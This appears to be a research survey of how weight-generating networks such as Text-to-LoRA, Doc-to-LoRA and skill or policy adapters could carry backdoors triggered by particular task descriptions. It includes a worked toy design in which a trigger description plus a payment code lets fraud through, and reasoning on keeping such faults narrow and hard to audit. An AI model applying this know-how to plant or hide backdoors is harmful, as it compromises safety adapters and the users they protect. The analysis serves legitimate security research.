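# Backdoors in Weight-Generating Networks That Are Triggered by Particular Task Descriptions

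## How one network produces the weights of another from a description

A weight generator is a neural network that outputs the weights of another neural network. A user types a description of a task, such as "solve arithmetic word problems", and the generator returns weights that fit a network to that task. A backdoored generator might return compromised networks for a few chosen descriptions and sound ones for all others, so that ordinary testing misses the fault. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that tests exactly this, so the evidence has to come from theory and from work on related systems.

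### Backdoors

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a network shows only when a chosen feature, the trigger, is present. It is the usual way to compromise a network without harming its everyday performance. Suppose a company buys an image classifier that recognises road signs. Whoever trained it added pictures of stop signs with a small yellow square in one corner to the training data and labelled them "speed limit". The classifier handles ordinary signs well, but it outputs "speed limit" when it is given a stop sign with a yellow square.

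Researchers describe such a model with two numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger that the model gets right. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's chosen outcome. If the road-sign classifier is right on 9,500 of 10,000 plain photographs, its clean accuracy is 95%. If it outputs "speed limit" for 970 of 1,000 stop signs with the square, its attack success rate is 97%. A buyer who tests it on plain photographs measures only its clean accuracy, and can't detect a fault from that if an honestly trained classifier would score about the same.

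The yellow square is part of the data the classifier processes in use. With a weight generator, a trigger could also be in the description from which the generator produces the network.

### Hypernetworks and low-rank adapters

The commonest kind of weight generator is the hypernetwork, and the usual reference for the idea is *Hypernetworks*, a 2016 paper by David Ha, Andrew Dai and Quoc Le. In symbols, a generator is a function

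$$\theta = h(c;\, \phi)$$

Here $c$ is the conditioning input, which determines what kind of network the generator produces. The generator has its own weights, $\phi$, and emits the weights $\theta$ of another network, called the emitted network. Training adjusts $\phi$, which then stays fixed. Only $c$ changes from one use to the next, so the generator's response to every possible description is already determined by the end of training.

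The conditioning input can also be numerical. In *Task-Agnostic Low-Rank Adapters for Unseen English Dialects* (2023), it is a list of numbers between 0 and 1 that records the grammatical features of a dialect. Generating weights from written descriptions predates the current systems. In *Learning to Generate Task-Specific Adapters from Task Description*, Ye and Ren (2021) built a hypernetwork that took a question such as "Are mountain bikes allowed at this national park?" and generated small extra modules for BART, a text-to-text language model. They considered it infeasible to generate all the parameters of a model that size.

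Most recent generators for language models get round the size problem by emitting LoRA adapters. LoRA stands for low-rank adaptation, a method for adjusting a large model cheaply. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, leave the original weight matrix $W_0$ untouched and add an update that is the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + \Delta W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ is a $d \times k$ matrix, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is small.

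In Mistral-7B, an open language model with about seven billion parameters, each layer's attention mechanism has a query projection matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16,777,216 entries. At rank 8, $B$ holds 4,096 × 8 = 32,768 numbers and $A$ holds another 32,768, so the adapter for this matrix has 65,536 numbers, one for every 256 in the original. The low rank also limits the update, which can change the projection's output in at most eight independent directions. The same layer's value projection has 4,096 inputs and 1,024 outputs, so its adapter needs 8 × (4,096 + 1,024) = 40,960 numbers. The two adapters together have 106,496 numbers per layer, or 3,407,872 over the model's 32 layers.

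An adapter can be kept in a separate file or merged into the model's weights. Hu and colleagues point out that an operator can compute $W_0 + BA$ once and store the sum, which has the same shape as the original matrix, so the model runs at the same speed. To change tasks, the operator subtracts $BA$ and adds the product for the new task. Adapting only GPT-3's query and value matrices at rank 4 shrank the file for each task from 350 GB to 35 MB.

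### Text-to-LoRA, step by step

*Text-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the separate training run for each adapter with a hypernetwork. In the main experiments, the hypernetwork generates rank-8 adapters for the query and value projections of Mistral-7B, so each output consists of the 3,407,872 numbers counted above.

First, a model called a text encoder turns the written description into a vector. Charakorn and colleagues used an existing encoder that outputs 1,024 numbers, which a linear layer reduces to 64. The hypernetwork also takes two vectors of 32 numbers each, learned during training, that specify which matrix the weights are for. One identifies the module (query or value) and the other identifies the layer. Joining the three vectors gives a single vector of 128 numbers.

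That vector passes through a stack of small feed-forward blocks and a final linear layer. In the largest version, this layer outputs all the entries of $A$ and $B$ at once. The hypernetwork processes all 64 combinations of module and layer as a single batch, so one forward pass yields a complete adapter. The largest version has about 55 million weights, sixteen times as many as the adapter it produces. Smaller versions, with 34 million and 5 million weights, output the adapter in smaller pieces. Most of the weights are in the final layer, because its size grows with the size of its output.

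In one of the paper's examples, Mistral-7B's answer to a word problem depended on the description used to generate its adapter. The problem was to find the total number of sheep in three cities. Seattle has 20, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston, so the answer is 260. Mistral-7B answered 240 both without an adapter and with one generated from "solve this task please". It answered 260 with an adapter generated from a description of mathematical reasoning. It also answered 260 with one generated from a description of programming and algorithmic thinking, this time using a numbered list of steps.

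Charakorn and colleagues trained the hypernetwork in two ways. The simpler one is reconstruction. The researchers first collect a library of finished adapters, each with descriptions of its task, and then adjust $\phi$ to reduce the average absolute difference between the generated adapter and the stored one:

$$L(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\,\big|\Delta W_i - h(c_i;\, \phi)\big|$$

The library can consist of adapters that other people have published. Copying nine adapters took about ten minutes of training, and copying 479 took about ten hours.

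The other way, supervised fine-tuning, uses no finished adapters. Each training step draws a task and one of its descriptions, generates an adapter, installs it in the frozen language model and measures the error on examples of the task. The error signal then travels back through the language model to the hypernetwork and changes $\phi$. Ye and Ren had trained their BART system on the same principle. Text-to-LoRA was trained on 479 tasks from the public collection Super-NaturalInstructions, with 128 descriptions per task, all written by GPT-4o mini.

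Supervised fine-tuning worked better than reconstruction on tasks outside the training set. Averaged over the three sizes of hypernetwork, it scored 66.3% on ten benchmarks, against 61.8% for reconstruction. Charakorn and colleagues attribute the difference to the library of adapters that reconstruction copies. They found almost no correlation between the similarity of two task descriptions and the similarity of their adapters' $A$ and $B$ matrices. A hypernetwork trained to copy such a library therefore learns little about which weights to produce for descriptions that fall between its examples. The correlation is weak partly because many different pairs of $A$ and $B$ have the same product. The similarity of the full products did correlate with that of the descriptions, at 0.17 to 0.38, but training on the full products did not help.

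Later work has turned the same method to documents, code repositories and agents' skills, as *vSFT* (2026) recounts.

### Tina and Drag-and-Drop LLMs

A generator can also be a diffusion model, the type of network used in many image generators. It learns to remove noise from corrupted examples and can then turn pure noise into a new example. *Text-to-Model* (Li, Gao and Wu, 2024) applies this method to weights. Its system, Tina, produces image classifiers for users who need only ten of a dataset's hundred classes.

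To make the training data, Li and colleagues fine-tuned one general classifier on about 1,000 different selections of classes and saved the weights each time. They flattened each set of weights into a long vector, cut it into chunks and added a random amount of noise. The diffusion model takes three inputs: the noisy vector, a number that gives the noise level, and the description. Its training target is the clean vector:

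$$\min_{\phi} \sum_{k,\,j} \big\| \theta_k - G_\phi\big(T(t_k),\, \theta_k^{\,j},\, j\big) \big\|^2$$

Here $t_k$ is the description of task $k$, $T$ is the text encoder, and $\theta_k^{\,j}$ is the weight vector at noise level $j$. The frozen encoder comes from CLIP, which maps texts and images into a shared vector space. In its basic form, a description is an ordered list of class names such as "telephone" and "rabbit". The order matters because the first output of the generated classifier has to correspond to the first class listed.

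To produce a new classifier, Tina starts from random noise and refines it step by step, guided by the description. The generated weights therefore depend on both the description and the starting noise, whereas Text-to-LoRA takes only the description. Tina also works on a much smaller scale. It generated all of the roughly 5,000 parameters in a small network, but only the last layer of ResNet-20, which holds about 640 of that network's roughly 272,000 parameters.

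*Drag-and-Drop LLMs* (Liang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) also generates LoRA adapters for language models, but from a batch of sample questions without answers rather than a description. For common-sense reasoning, the batch has 128 questions. A frozen text encoder turns the batch into vectors, which a convolutional network expands into a full set of adapter matrices.

For each dataset, Liang and colleagues trained adapters and saved many checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights at successive points in training. They then paired randomly chosen batches of questions with randomly chosen checkpoints from the same dataset and trained the generator to reduce the squared difference between its output and the paired checkpoint. When the batches contained only questions, the generated adapters scored 51.6% on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. When the batches also contained the answers,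 the score fell to 27.0%, probably because multiple-choice letters look the same in every dataset and make the datasets harder to tell apart.

Tina and Drag-and-Drop LLMs both learn to copy saved weights, an approach that worked badly for Text-to-LoRA on new tasks. Their training sets may explain why it worked better for them. Tina's classifiers all descend from one general model, and Li and colleagues suspect that this is why the classifiers' weights lie close together. Drag-and-Drop LLMs had many checkpoints and many batches of questions for each dataset, and the datasets in each experiment were of one kind. When it had only two datasets to train on, it lost its advantage on new ones.

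### How well generated adapters perform

For tasks in its training library, Text-to-LoRA generates adapters that perform almost as well as the originals. The largest version of a hypernetwork trained to copy nine adapters averaged 73.3% on the nine benchmarks, the same as the original adapters. The model without any adapter scored 55.8%.

New tasks are harder. The table compares Mistral-7B alone, with an adapter generated from a description (by the largest version of the generator, trained with supervised fine-tuning), and with an adapter trained on the benchmark's own training data. All figures are percentages from Charakorn and colleagues.

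| Benchmark | No adapter | Generated adapter | Adapter trained on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 65.4 | 77.5 | 76.6 |
| ARC-Easy (science questions) | 77.8 | 88.9 | 89.9 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 71.6 | 85.0 | 89.4 |
| HellaSwag (choosing an ending) | 49.7 | 66.5 | 92.6 |
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 54.2 | 75.5 | 85.0 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 72.8 | 82.1 | 69.9 |
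| WinoGrande (resolving references) | 45.0 | 64.2 | 51.1 |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 43.1 | 51.9 | 52.1 |
| Average of the eight | 60.0 | 73.9 | 75.8 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 40.9 | 45.8 | 53.5 |

The averages make the generated adapters look better than they are. The trained adapters for PIQA and WinoGrande had overfitted their training data, and the generated ones beat them by more than 12 points. On the other seven benchmarks, the trained adapters lead by about 7 points on average, and by 26 points on HellaSwag.

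The description accounts for only part of the gain over the bare model. Charakorn and colleagues also trained a single adapter on all the training tasks, and it averaged 71.9% on the eight benchmarks without any description. Tailoring the adapter to a description added 2 points. With Llama-3.1-8B as the base model, the advantage over a shared adapter was 0.4 points across ten benchmarks. Ye and Ren found a similarly modest effect in the earlier BART system, where the share of tasks on which it scored above 90% rose from 3.98% to 4.43%.

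The headline result for Drag-and-Drop LLMs, an average improvement of 21 points on common-sense reasoning, is measured against the adapters in the generator's own training set, which had been trained on other datasets. Some of these were very poor at the test task. On BoolQ, where guessing would get about half the questions right, they scored 13.5% and the generated adapters 44.9%. Other comparisons in Liang and colleagues' paper are more informative. On GSM8K, the generated adapters beat the training adapters by 23.4 points but the unmodified model by only 1.9. On ARC-Challenge, the generated adapters scored 51.6%, against 38.3% for the unmodified model and 40.7% for an adapter trained on ARC-Challenge itself for about 75 steps. After 300 steps, the trained adapter was slightly ahead.

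The main results for Tina compare its generated classifiers with other ways of tailoring a general model. The strongest simple alternative keeps the general classifier and deletes the outputs for unwanted classes. On combinations of classes not used in training, Li and colleagues report an average accuracy of 80.6% for Tina with ResNet-20 and 77.5% for this alternative. These figures do not show how close Tina comes to a classifier fine-tuned for the ten requested classes. When none of the requested classes had appeared in training, Tina's accuracy was 30.9%, well above chance for ten classes but far below the 62.5% it reached on familiar classes in the same experiment.

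Charakorn and colleagues measured how much these scores depend on the conditioning input. They gave the hypernetwork trained on nine adapters four kinds of text. The average score was 73.3% with descriptions from its training set, 72.2% with new descriptions of the same tasks, and 63.5% with random strings of characters. With descriptions of the wrong task it was 51.4%, which is worse than the 55.8% of the model with no adapter. Even a generator that nobody has tampered with can therefore produce good weights for one description and harmful weights for another.

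The published tests cover only thirty descriptions, three for each of ten benchmarks. Each Text-to-LoRA score in the table is an average over three adapters, each generated from a different description of the benchmark. GPT-4o mini wrote these descriptions as well as the training descriptions, and Charakorn and colleagues warn that real users may write worse ones.

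## Where weight generators are used and who writes the descriptions

Text-to-LoRA takes a short description of a task. The generators that followed it in 2026 take whole documents, instructions for software agents, safety policies and the internal activations of other models. Often the person who runs the generated network did not write the input used to generate it. All of these systems are research prototypes that their developers tested on benchmarks. Researchers from Sakana AI, Alibaba, Tencent and the phone maker OPPO worked on some of them, but the papers describe deployment as a future possibility.

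### Documents

*Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator that turns a document into a LoRA adapter. With the adapter, a language model can answer questions about the document without having the text in its prompt. For a text of 128,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), this reduced the extra memory needed to answer a question from more than 12 GB to less than 50 MB. On SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions, the model with an adapter reached 82.5% of the score that the base model achieved with the passage in its prompt. Generating an adapter took less than a second.

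The user chooses the document, but somebody else may have written it, as with a contract or a manual. Charakorn and colleagues suggest that users could load long private documents this way. They also call safety and alignment prompts "prime candidates for internalization", and the developer would write those.

Doc-to-LoRA cuts a long document into chunks of about 8,000 tokens, passes each chunk through the generator separately, and joins the resulting rank-8 pieces into one adapter. A 32,000-token document therefore yields four pieces and an adapter of rank 32. If a passage could act as a description trigger, it would need to appear in only one chunk, and its author need not have written the rest of the document.

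The input can also be something other than text. In one experiment, the researchers fed the generator activations from a model that processes both images and text. A text-only model with the resulting adapters then sorted pictures into ten categories with 75% accuracy, although the generator's training had included no images. A generator can evidently respond meaningfully to inputs very unlike its training data, which makes it hard to bound the range of possible triggers.

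In *SHINE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) aim to convert any coherent text into an adapter, and illustrate the idea with the last paragraphs of *The Great Gatsby*. They pretrained their generator on 6 billion tokens. Other groups have already adopted the design, including two that work on agents' skills.

Both teams have published their code. A trained version of Text-to-LoRA is also public, and the Doc-to-LoRA team used it as a baseline. With public weights, an outside investigator can test as many descriptions as they like, but anyone can also alter a generator and republish it under a plausible name.

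### Written skills for agents

A skill is a set of written instructions for carrying out a certain kind of task. Software agents usually receive skills in their prompts, but Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Parametric Skills*, convert each skill into an adapter. They collected about 106,000 skills to train their generator. They crawled some from public sources, including GitHub, the software registry npm and the skill directory skills.sh, and used language models to extract others from records of agents' earlier work.

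Strangers therefore wrote part of the training material. Zhao and colleagues filtered out crawled skills that were invalid or uninformative. A model also checked that each extracted skill was supported by the record, practical, reusable and nontrivial. These criteria measure usefulness, and a harmful instruction could meet all of them.

The benefit of converting skills into adapters varies. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, the language model Qwen3-8B completed 93.4% of tasks with a generated adapter and 75.9% with the skill in its prompt. On SkillEval, a benchmark of more realistic agent tasks, the smaller Qwen3.5-4B scored 57.8 with an adapter and 58.6 with no skill.

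For tasks that call for several skills, Zhao and colleagues got the best results by joining the skills' texts and converting them into one adapter. This scored 50.9, against 47.0 for the better of two ways of combining separate adapters. Such an adapter can depend on text written by several people, none of whom sees the whole conditioning input.

In another experiment, a model wrote the skill text, the generator converted it into an adapter, the agent attempted the task, and a verifier judged the solution. If the verifier rejected it, a model revised the text and the cycle repeated. An extension of this loop blended the adapters from successful attempts into a shared adapter that influenced all later tasks, which raised the score on single-skill tasks from 46.9 to 56.5. The verifier judges only the solution, so a compromised adapter that solved its task correctly would also enter the blend.

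*LatentSkill* (2026) describes a similar system with a generator pretrained on about 171,000 skill documents from GitHub. An operator converts each skill into an adapter once and stores the adapter for later use. Qwen3-8B completed 74.3% of household tasks of familiar kinds with the adapters, compared with 52.9% with the same skills in the prompt.

LatentSkill presents the removal of the skill text from the prompt as a security benefit. Under an attack that tried to hijack the agent's instructions, the agent's success rate fell from 52.9% to 8.6% with the skill in the prompt, and from 74.3% to 38.6% with the adapter. This is good evidence about attackers who can tamper with prompts, but it has no bearing on a compromised generator, because the generator in these tests was sound. Moving the skill into the weights also has a drawback, since anyone who later reviews the agent's prompts won't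 see the skill instructions that shaped its behaviour.

### Inputs written by other models

In *vSFT*, another program writes the conditioning input. When an agent fails at a task, a supervisor model reviews the attempt and writes advice. The generator turns this advice, along with the system prompt and some worked examples, into an adapter for the next attempt. The supervisor can be the agent itself or a commercial model that the operator accesses over the internet. If it is a commercial model, a company that is not involved in running the agent supplies some of the text that determines the agent's weights.

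In *Good Agentic Friends Do Not Just Give Verbal Advice*, Bao, Wang and colleagues (2026) replace written messages between agents with weight updates. One agent plans how to reason about a question, and another recalls relevant knowledge. A generator turns their hidden states, the numbers inside the models as they process the question, into a weight update for a third agent, which answers. The system then discards the update. On GSM8K's arithmetic problems, the third agent scored 92.1% with these updates and 85.0% alone. With written messages it scored 93.8%, but the agents processed about six times as many tokens.

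The two advising agents process the user's question, so the question influences the weights, and the third agent also receives it directly. A single phrase in the question could therefore act as both a description trigger and an input trigger. People can read the messages agents normally exchange but cannot easily interpret a weight update. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that this may complicate debugging, attribution and safety auditing.

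### Safety policies

A fault in a weight generator could be especially harmful when the adapter is itself a safety measure. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Compliance2LoRA*, consider a commercial service whose users are subject to different rules depending on their location, age and preferences. The developer supplies a policy text for each category of harm, such as violence, misinformation or privacy. The operator switches policies on or off for each user, and the generator produces an adapter for that combination.

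Eight policies can be combined in $2^8 = 256$ ways, too many to train a separate model for each. The operator could instead put the policy texts in the prompt, but that would increase the average request from 577 to 2,082 tokens.

Pathmanathan and Huang tested two language models on harmful requests and used a third model to judge whether the responses were safe. The larger model responded safely to 80.0% of the requests without an adapter and to 97.6% with an adapter for all the policies. In a separate comparison, which used only the first stage of training, the rate was 90.9% when the policy relevant to each request was switched off. Switching off a policy made less difference in categories such as violence, where the base model had already learned to refuse, so a faulty adapter would probably do less damage there too.

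So that each policy could be switched on or off, Pathmanathan and Huang trained the generator on responses written with and without it. An uncompromised generator therefore learns to produce less cautious behaviour in each category for users whose policy is off, and a compromised one could produce it for users whose policy is on.

Suppose that 2% of a service's users come under a policy on children's privacy, and that its exact wording triggers a fault. Their adapters do nothing, so their safety rate is the base model's 80.0%, while everyone else's remains 97.6%. The average over all users is then

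$$0.98 \times 97.6\% + 0.02 \times 80.0\% \approx 97.2\%$$

An operator who monitored only the average would see it drop by 0.4 points, although all of the harm would fall on the users the policy was meant to protect.

Measuring each group separately would reveal a fall of that size. Smaller changes would be harder to attribute, because Pathmanathan and Huang's generator has side effects. When they switched off the policies on privacy and sexual content together, the larger model reasoned about misinformation 34% more often, even though they had not changed the misinformation policy.

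### Checking a file that does not exist yet

People commonly share ready-made adapters on public hubs. Everyone who downloads a given version gets the same file, so one user can scan it and publish the result for the others. The scan may miss a backdoor, but it checks the same weights that people will run.

Developers can also share a generator as a file on a hub. Scanning that file is different from scanning the generator's adapters, which do not exist until someone supplies an input. The vSFT paper presents generating adapters on demand as an advantage, because operators can store and edit adapters as text and turn them into weights only when needed. The table shows how often each system would make a new adapter and when someone could check it.

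| System | New adapter for each | Opportunity to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Ready-made adapter on a hub | Uploaded version | Before anyone downloads it |
| Compliance2LoRA | Combination of policies | Before launch, if the policy texts are fixed |
| LatentSkill | Skill | When the operator converts the skill library |
| Doc-to-LoRA and SHINE | Document | Before the user's first question |
| vSFT | Attempt at a task | Between attempts |
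| Weight updates between agents | Question | While the user waits for an answer |

An operator with eight fixed policies could generate all 256 adapters in advance and test every one. Thirty policies would allow more than a billion combinations, so the operator would have to check only those that users need. Scanning a library of 171,000 skills is also manageable, since it would take about two days at one second per skill.

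Checks are harder to fit in when users supply the input. Doc-to-LoRA's faster mode generated adapters for long documents in about 0.2 seconds, so the same one-second scan would take about five times as long as generating the adapter. That delay might be acceptable once per document, but for the agents that exchange weight updates, it would add a second to every answer.

The published procedures for vSFT and for these agents go straight from generating an adapter to running it. A personal adapter also lacks the protection of having many users. If only one person ever submits a particular document, nobody else runs the same weights, so nobody else can report a problem with them.

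A lack of reported incidents would be weak evidence that weight generators are free of backdoors. Attackers have little to gain from prototypes, and some of these systems do not keep the generated weights that an investigator would examine. vSFT replaces the adapter at each attempt, and Bao and colleagues' system discards each update after one answer. An investigator would need the same version of the generator and the exact input to reproduce a suspect adapter.

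Operators could also mistake a compromised adapter for a poor one. Zhao and colleagues tested a generator that had SHINE's general pretraining but none of their own training on skills. With its adapters, Qwen3-8B's success rate on household tasks was 18.6%, compared with 56.6% with no skill. An operator who saw a similar drop for one skill could reasonably blame the generator's training.

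## How a generator could behave differently for a few descriptions

A backdoored generator differs from a merely weak one in where it fails. To state this exactly, let $h(c;\, \phi)$ be a sound generator and let $\phi^*$ be different weights for the same architecture. The altered generator has a description-triggered backdoor if there is a small set of descriptions, $C^*$, for which

$$h(c;\, \phi^*) \approx h(c;\, \phi)\ \text{ when } c \notin C^*, \qquad h(c;\, \phi^*)\ \text{ is compromised when } c \in C^*$$

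The approximation sign refers to how the emitted networks behave, because adapters with quite different numbers can have the same effect. The set $C^*$ is small if people rarely submit the descriptions in it:

$$\Pr_{c \sim D}\,(c \in C^*) \le \varepsilon$$

Here $D$ is the distribution of descriptions that users submit, so $\varepsilon$ depends on who the users are. A phrase that accounts for one request in a million across a public service could be the only one a particular hospital submits.

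This definition adapts one by Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. They describe a game in which an attacker picks a function $f$, receives a randomly drawn input $x^*$ as the trigger, and must then produce a second function $f^*$ that differs from $f$ at $x^*$ but on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs overall. A defender receives either $f$ with an ordinary input or $f^*$ with its trigger, and must tell which pair it received. In the main version of the game, the functions output 0 or 1. For numerical outputs, such as weights, Christiano and colleagues suggest limiting the average squared difference to $\varepsilon$ and requiring a difference of at least 1 at the trigger.

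Very narrow changes are easy to write down. One example in the paper uses two functions that each take a list of $n$ values, all 0 or 1. The function $f$ outputs 1 when the last two values are both 1. The function $f^*$ does the same but also outputs 1 when the first $n-1$ values are all 1. They disagree only on the list with a 0 in last place and 1s everywhere else, which is one list in 1,048,576 when $n = 20$.

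A more general argument uses the VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension, a measure of how rich a class of functions is. It is the largest number $d$ of inputs on which the class can produce all $2^d$ patterns of 0s and 1s. Suppose a class of generators has a VC dimension of 3, where 0 means "emits a sound network" and 1 means "emits a compromised network". For some set of three descriptions, the class then includes a generator for each of the eight patterns. One of these generators is sound for all three descriptions, and three others each fail for exactly one. A sufficiently rich class therefore contains generators that fail for only one description in such a set, but the argument does not show whether training would ever produce them.

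An attacker also has a reason to keep $C^*$ small. In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) treat a backdoor as a second task that a model learns alongside its main one. The two tasks have different correct answers when the trigger is present, so a common trigger would lower the model's ordinary accuracy. They also distinguish triggers that someone must add to an input from "semantic" triggers, which ordinary inputs already contain. In one experiment, a model classified every review containing a certain name as positive. A description trigger would probably have to be semantic, since the victim usually writes the description and the attacker needs wording that the victim would choose anyway.

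### Triggers in the description and in the data

A description trigger on its own makes the generator produce a network that fails on ordinary inputs. If "flag fraudulent card payments" is in $C^*$, the resulting classifier misjudges ordinary payments. Its owner can discover this by testing that one classifier on ordinary data, so the fault goes unnoticed only if nobody tests a network generated from that description.

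A description trigger can also be combined with an input trigger. The network generated from the triggering description then misbehaves only when its data contain the input trigger, so its owner sees normal accuracy on ordinary data. Networks generated from other descriptions do not respond to the input trigger. To see the misbehavior, a tester would need to generate a network from the triggering description and run it on data containing the input trigger.

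Backdoors in finished networks can already require several triggers at once. *LoRA-Patch* (2026), which proposes a defence against backdoored adapters, includes an attack in which three triggers have to appear in the same input. With a weight generator, the triggers could arrive separately. One might be in the description an operator writes, and another in the data a customer supplies months later. Another attack in the paper responds to a topic instead of a fixed phrase. A description trigger could likewise cover every task that concerns a certain company.

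### An illustration with three weights

A toy example, with made-up numbers, shows how the two triggers could fit together. Suppose that every emitted network is a classifier that scores a payment as

$$s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3x_3$$

and blocks it if $s$ is above zero. The features $x_1$ and $x_2$ measure ordinary properties, such as the amount and the age of the account. The feature $x_3$ is 1 if the payment's reference line contains a certain code, and 0 otherwise. No payment in the ordinary data contains the code.

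The sound generator always sets $w_3$ to zero. The backdoored generator emits the same $w_1$ and $w_2$, but sets

$$w_3 = -20 \cdot \max(0,\ u \cdot c - 0.9)$$

Here $c$ is the vector for the user's description, and $u$ is the vector for the description the attacker chose. Both have length 1, so $u \cdot c$ equals 1 when they point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows.

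If the user types the chosen description, $u \cdot c = 1$ and $w_3 = -20 \times 0.1 = -2$. The classifier still blocks a fraudulent payment that scores 1 on the two ordinary features if its reference line is ordinary. If the reference line contains the code, the score falls to $1 - 2 = -1$ and the payment goes through. For a description with $u \cdot c$ of 0.8 or less, the expression in brackets is zero, so $w_3 = 0$ and the classifier is identical to the sound generator's. If the attacker had changed $w_1$ instead of $w_3$, the chosen description alone would have made the classifier misjudge ordinary payments, without the code.

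The function $\max(0, \cdot)$ is a standard component of neural networks, so this backdoor amounts to a single extra unit in the generator. Real adapters are harder for an attacker to work with because they contain millions of numbers, and usually no single number corresponds to a code in a reference line.

Rewording the description can stop the trigger from working. A paraphrase with $u \cdot c = 0.93$ gives $w_3 = -0.6$, so the payment with the code scores 0.4 and the classifier still blocks it. The score turns negative only when $u \cdot c$ exceeds 0.95. An attacker could make more paraphrases work as triggers by lowering the threshold in the formula from 0.9 to 0.8. The last column of the table shows the results.

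| Description | $u \cdot c$ | Score with the code, threshold 0.9 | Score with the code, threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's chosen description | 1.00 | −1.0 | −3.0 |
| Paraphrase of it | 0.93 | 0.4 | −1.6 |
| Similar task | 0.88 | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| Different task | 0.80 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The wider trigger still works for the paraphrase, but it also compromises the classifier for a similar task. That raises $\varepsilon$ and gives testers more descriptions that could expose the fault. A steeper slope would also cover the paraphrase, but changing the slope from −20 to −200 would give $w_3 = -20$ for the chosen description, and that weight might stand out beside the others.

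How hard this choice is depends on the text encoder. If the encoder gave every paraphrase a similarity above 0.95 and every other task a similarity below 0.9, the original formula would catch every paraphrase and no other task. The conflict arises when some paraphrases lie farther from the chosen description than similar tasks do. Text-to-LoRA's accuracy fell by only about one point when it was given new descriptions of familiar tasks, which suggests that a generator can treat paraphrases much alike. However, those nine benchmarks are fairly distinct, and average accuracy would not show whether a narrow trigger survived.

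The example also shows why further honest training might not remove the fault. Because $x_3$ is zero in every ordinary payment, $w_3$ has no effect on the classifier's errors, so supervised fine-tuning provides no signal to change it. But reconstruction would push $w_3$ back towards zero if the library held a clean classifier for the chosen description.

### Would the fault spread to similar tasks?

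The extra unit in the toy example responds only to the chosen description and its neighbours. A trained generator, however, uses most of its weights for every description, and its output tends to change smoothly as the description changes. Training it to produce a bad network for one task could therefore damage the networks it produces for similar tasks, and a tester might notice the damage without trying a description in $C^*$.

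*When LoRA Betrays* (2026), a paper on backdoors in image generators, raises a version of this objection for low-rank updates. It compares such an update to a low-pass filter, which lets gradual changes through and suppresses sudden ones. For example, an attacker might want a model to draw a car for "a car" but a cat for "a cool car". These prompts are very similar, and the paper reports that fine-tuning directly on such conflicting examples is unstable and does not reliably produce the attack.

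This limit applies less directly to weight generators. The adapters they produce are low-rank, but the generator itself has to tell the descriptions apart, and Text-to-LoRA trains all 55 million of its generator's weights. The limit would matter more if an attacker altered a published generator with a low-rank update.

Research on language models also suggests that narrow faults are harder to learn than broad ones. Models fine-tuned on a narrow set of harmful examples can start to give harmful answers in unrelated settings. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that models can learn the narrow task alone, but that the general solution is more stable and more efficient. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, an account of the same research, Anna and Ed explain that they kept the harm narrow by adding a penalty for changes in the model's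 behaviour in other domains. The resulting models gave bad medical advice but did not give misaligned answers to general questions. The method worked even with rank-1 adapters, so a low rank does not by itself force a fault to spread, although medicine is a much broader target than one task description.

The closest evidence about hypernetworks comes from von Oswald, Henning and colleagues (2019), in *Continual learning with hypernetworks*. They wanted a generator to learn tasks one after another without forgetting the earlier ones. Each task had its own vector, $c_t$, and the generator produced a separate set of weights from each vector. When they trained it on a new task $T$, they added a penalty for changing the weights that it emitted for the old tasks:

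$$L = L_{\text{task}}(T) + \frac{\beta}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \big\| h(c_t;\, \phi_{\text{old}}) - h(c_t;\, \phi_{\text{new}}) \big\|^2$$

The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Calculating the penalty requires only the old vectors and a copy of the generator saved before the new training, not the old training data.

With $\beta$ at zero, the generator learned the latest task and forgot the earlier ones, as the smoothness objection predicts, but with the penalty it kept them. In one experiment, it learned CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten classes, and then further groups of ten classes from CIFAR-100. It produced the weights of a ResNet-32, a fairly deep image classifier, and forgetting almost disappeared. In another, it learned to read handwritten digits under 100 rearrangements of the pixels, losing little accuracy on the early ones. The generator had no more weights than the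 models von Oswald and colleagues compared it with, so it wasn't simply storing a full copy of each network.

All these tasks were harmless, but the penalty works the same way for any new task, so it would hold the other networks in place just as well if the new task were to emit a compromised network. The experiments are good evidence that someone who controls the training can stop a change from spreading to a list of known descriptions, but weaker evidence about descriptions not on the list, where the penalty has no direct effect.

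One experiment gives an idea of what happens between the listed points. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a generator on five tasks, each requiring it to produce a network that tells two digits apart. They represented each task by only two numbers, so they could map accuracy for every pair of numbers. For the last task, accuracy was high in a limited region and declined gradually around it. The first task's region was so large that it included the pairs representing later tasks. A compromised network might have a similarly gradual border, and descriptions near it would get partly altered weights, like the paraphrase in the toy example.

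An attacker would have far more room to separate tasks in a text-conditioned generator such as Text-to-LoRA, which represents each description by 64 numbers, than von Oswald and colleagues had with two. But the attacker would have less control over where each task is placed, because a frozen text encoder fixes the position of every description in advance, whereas von Oswald and colleagues let training choose the vector for each task.

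Generated adapters vary smoothly on a coarse scale. In *LatentSkill*, adapters for skills from different domains form separate clusters, and Charakorn and colleagues found that Text-to-LoRA's adapters cluster by meaning. A fault that covers a whole domain would probably be easier to train into a generator than one confined to a single phrase, but nobody seems to have measured how narrow such a fault can be.

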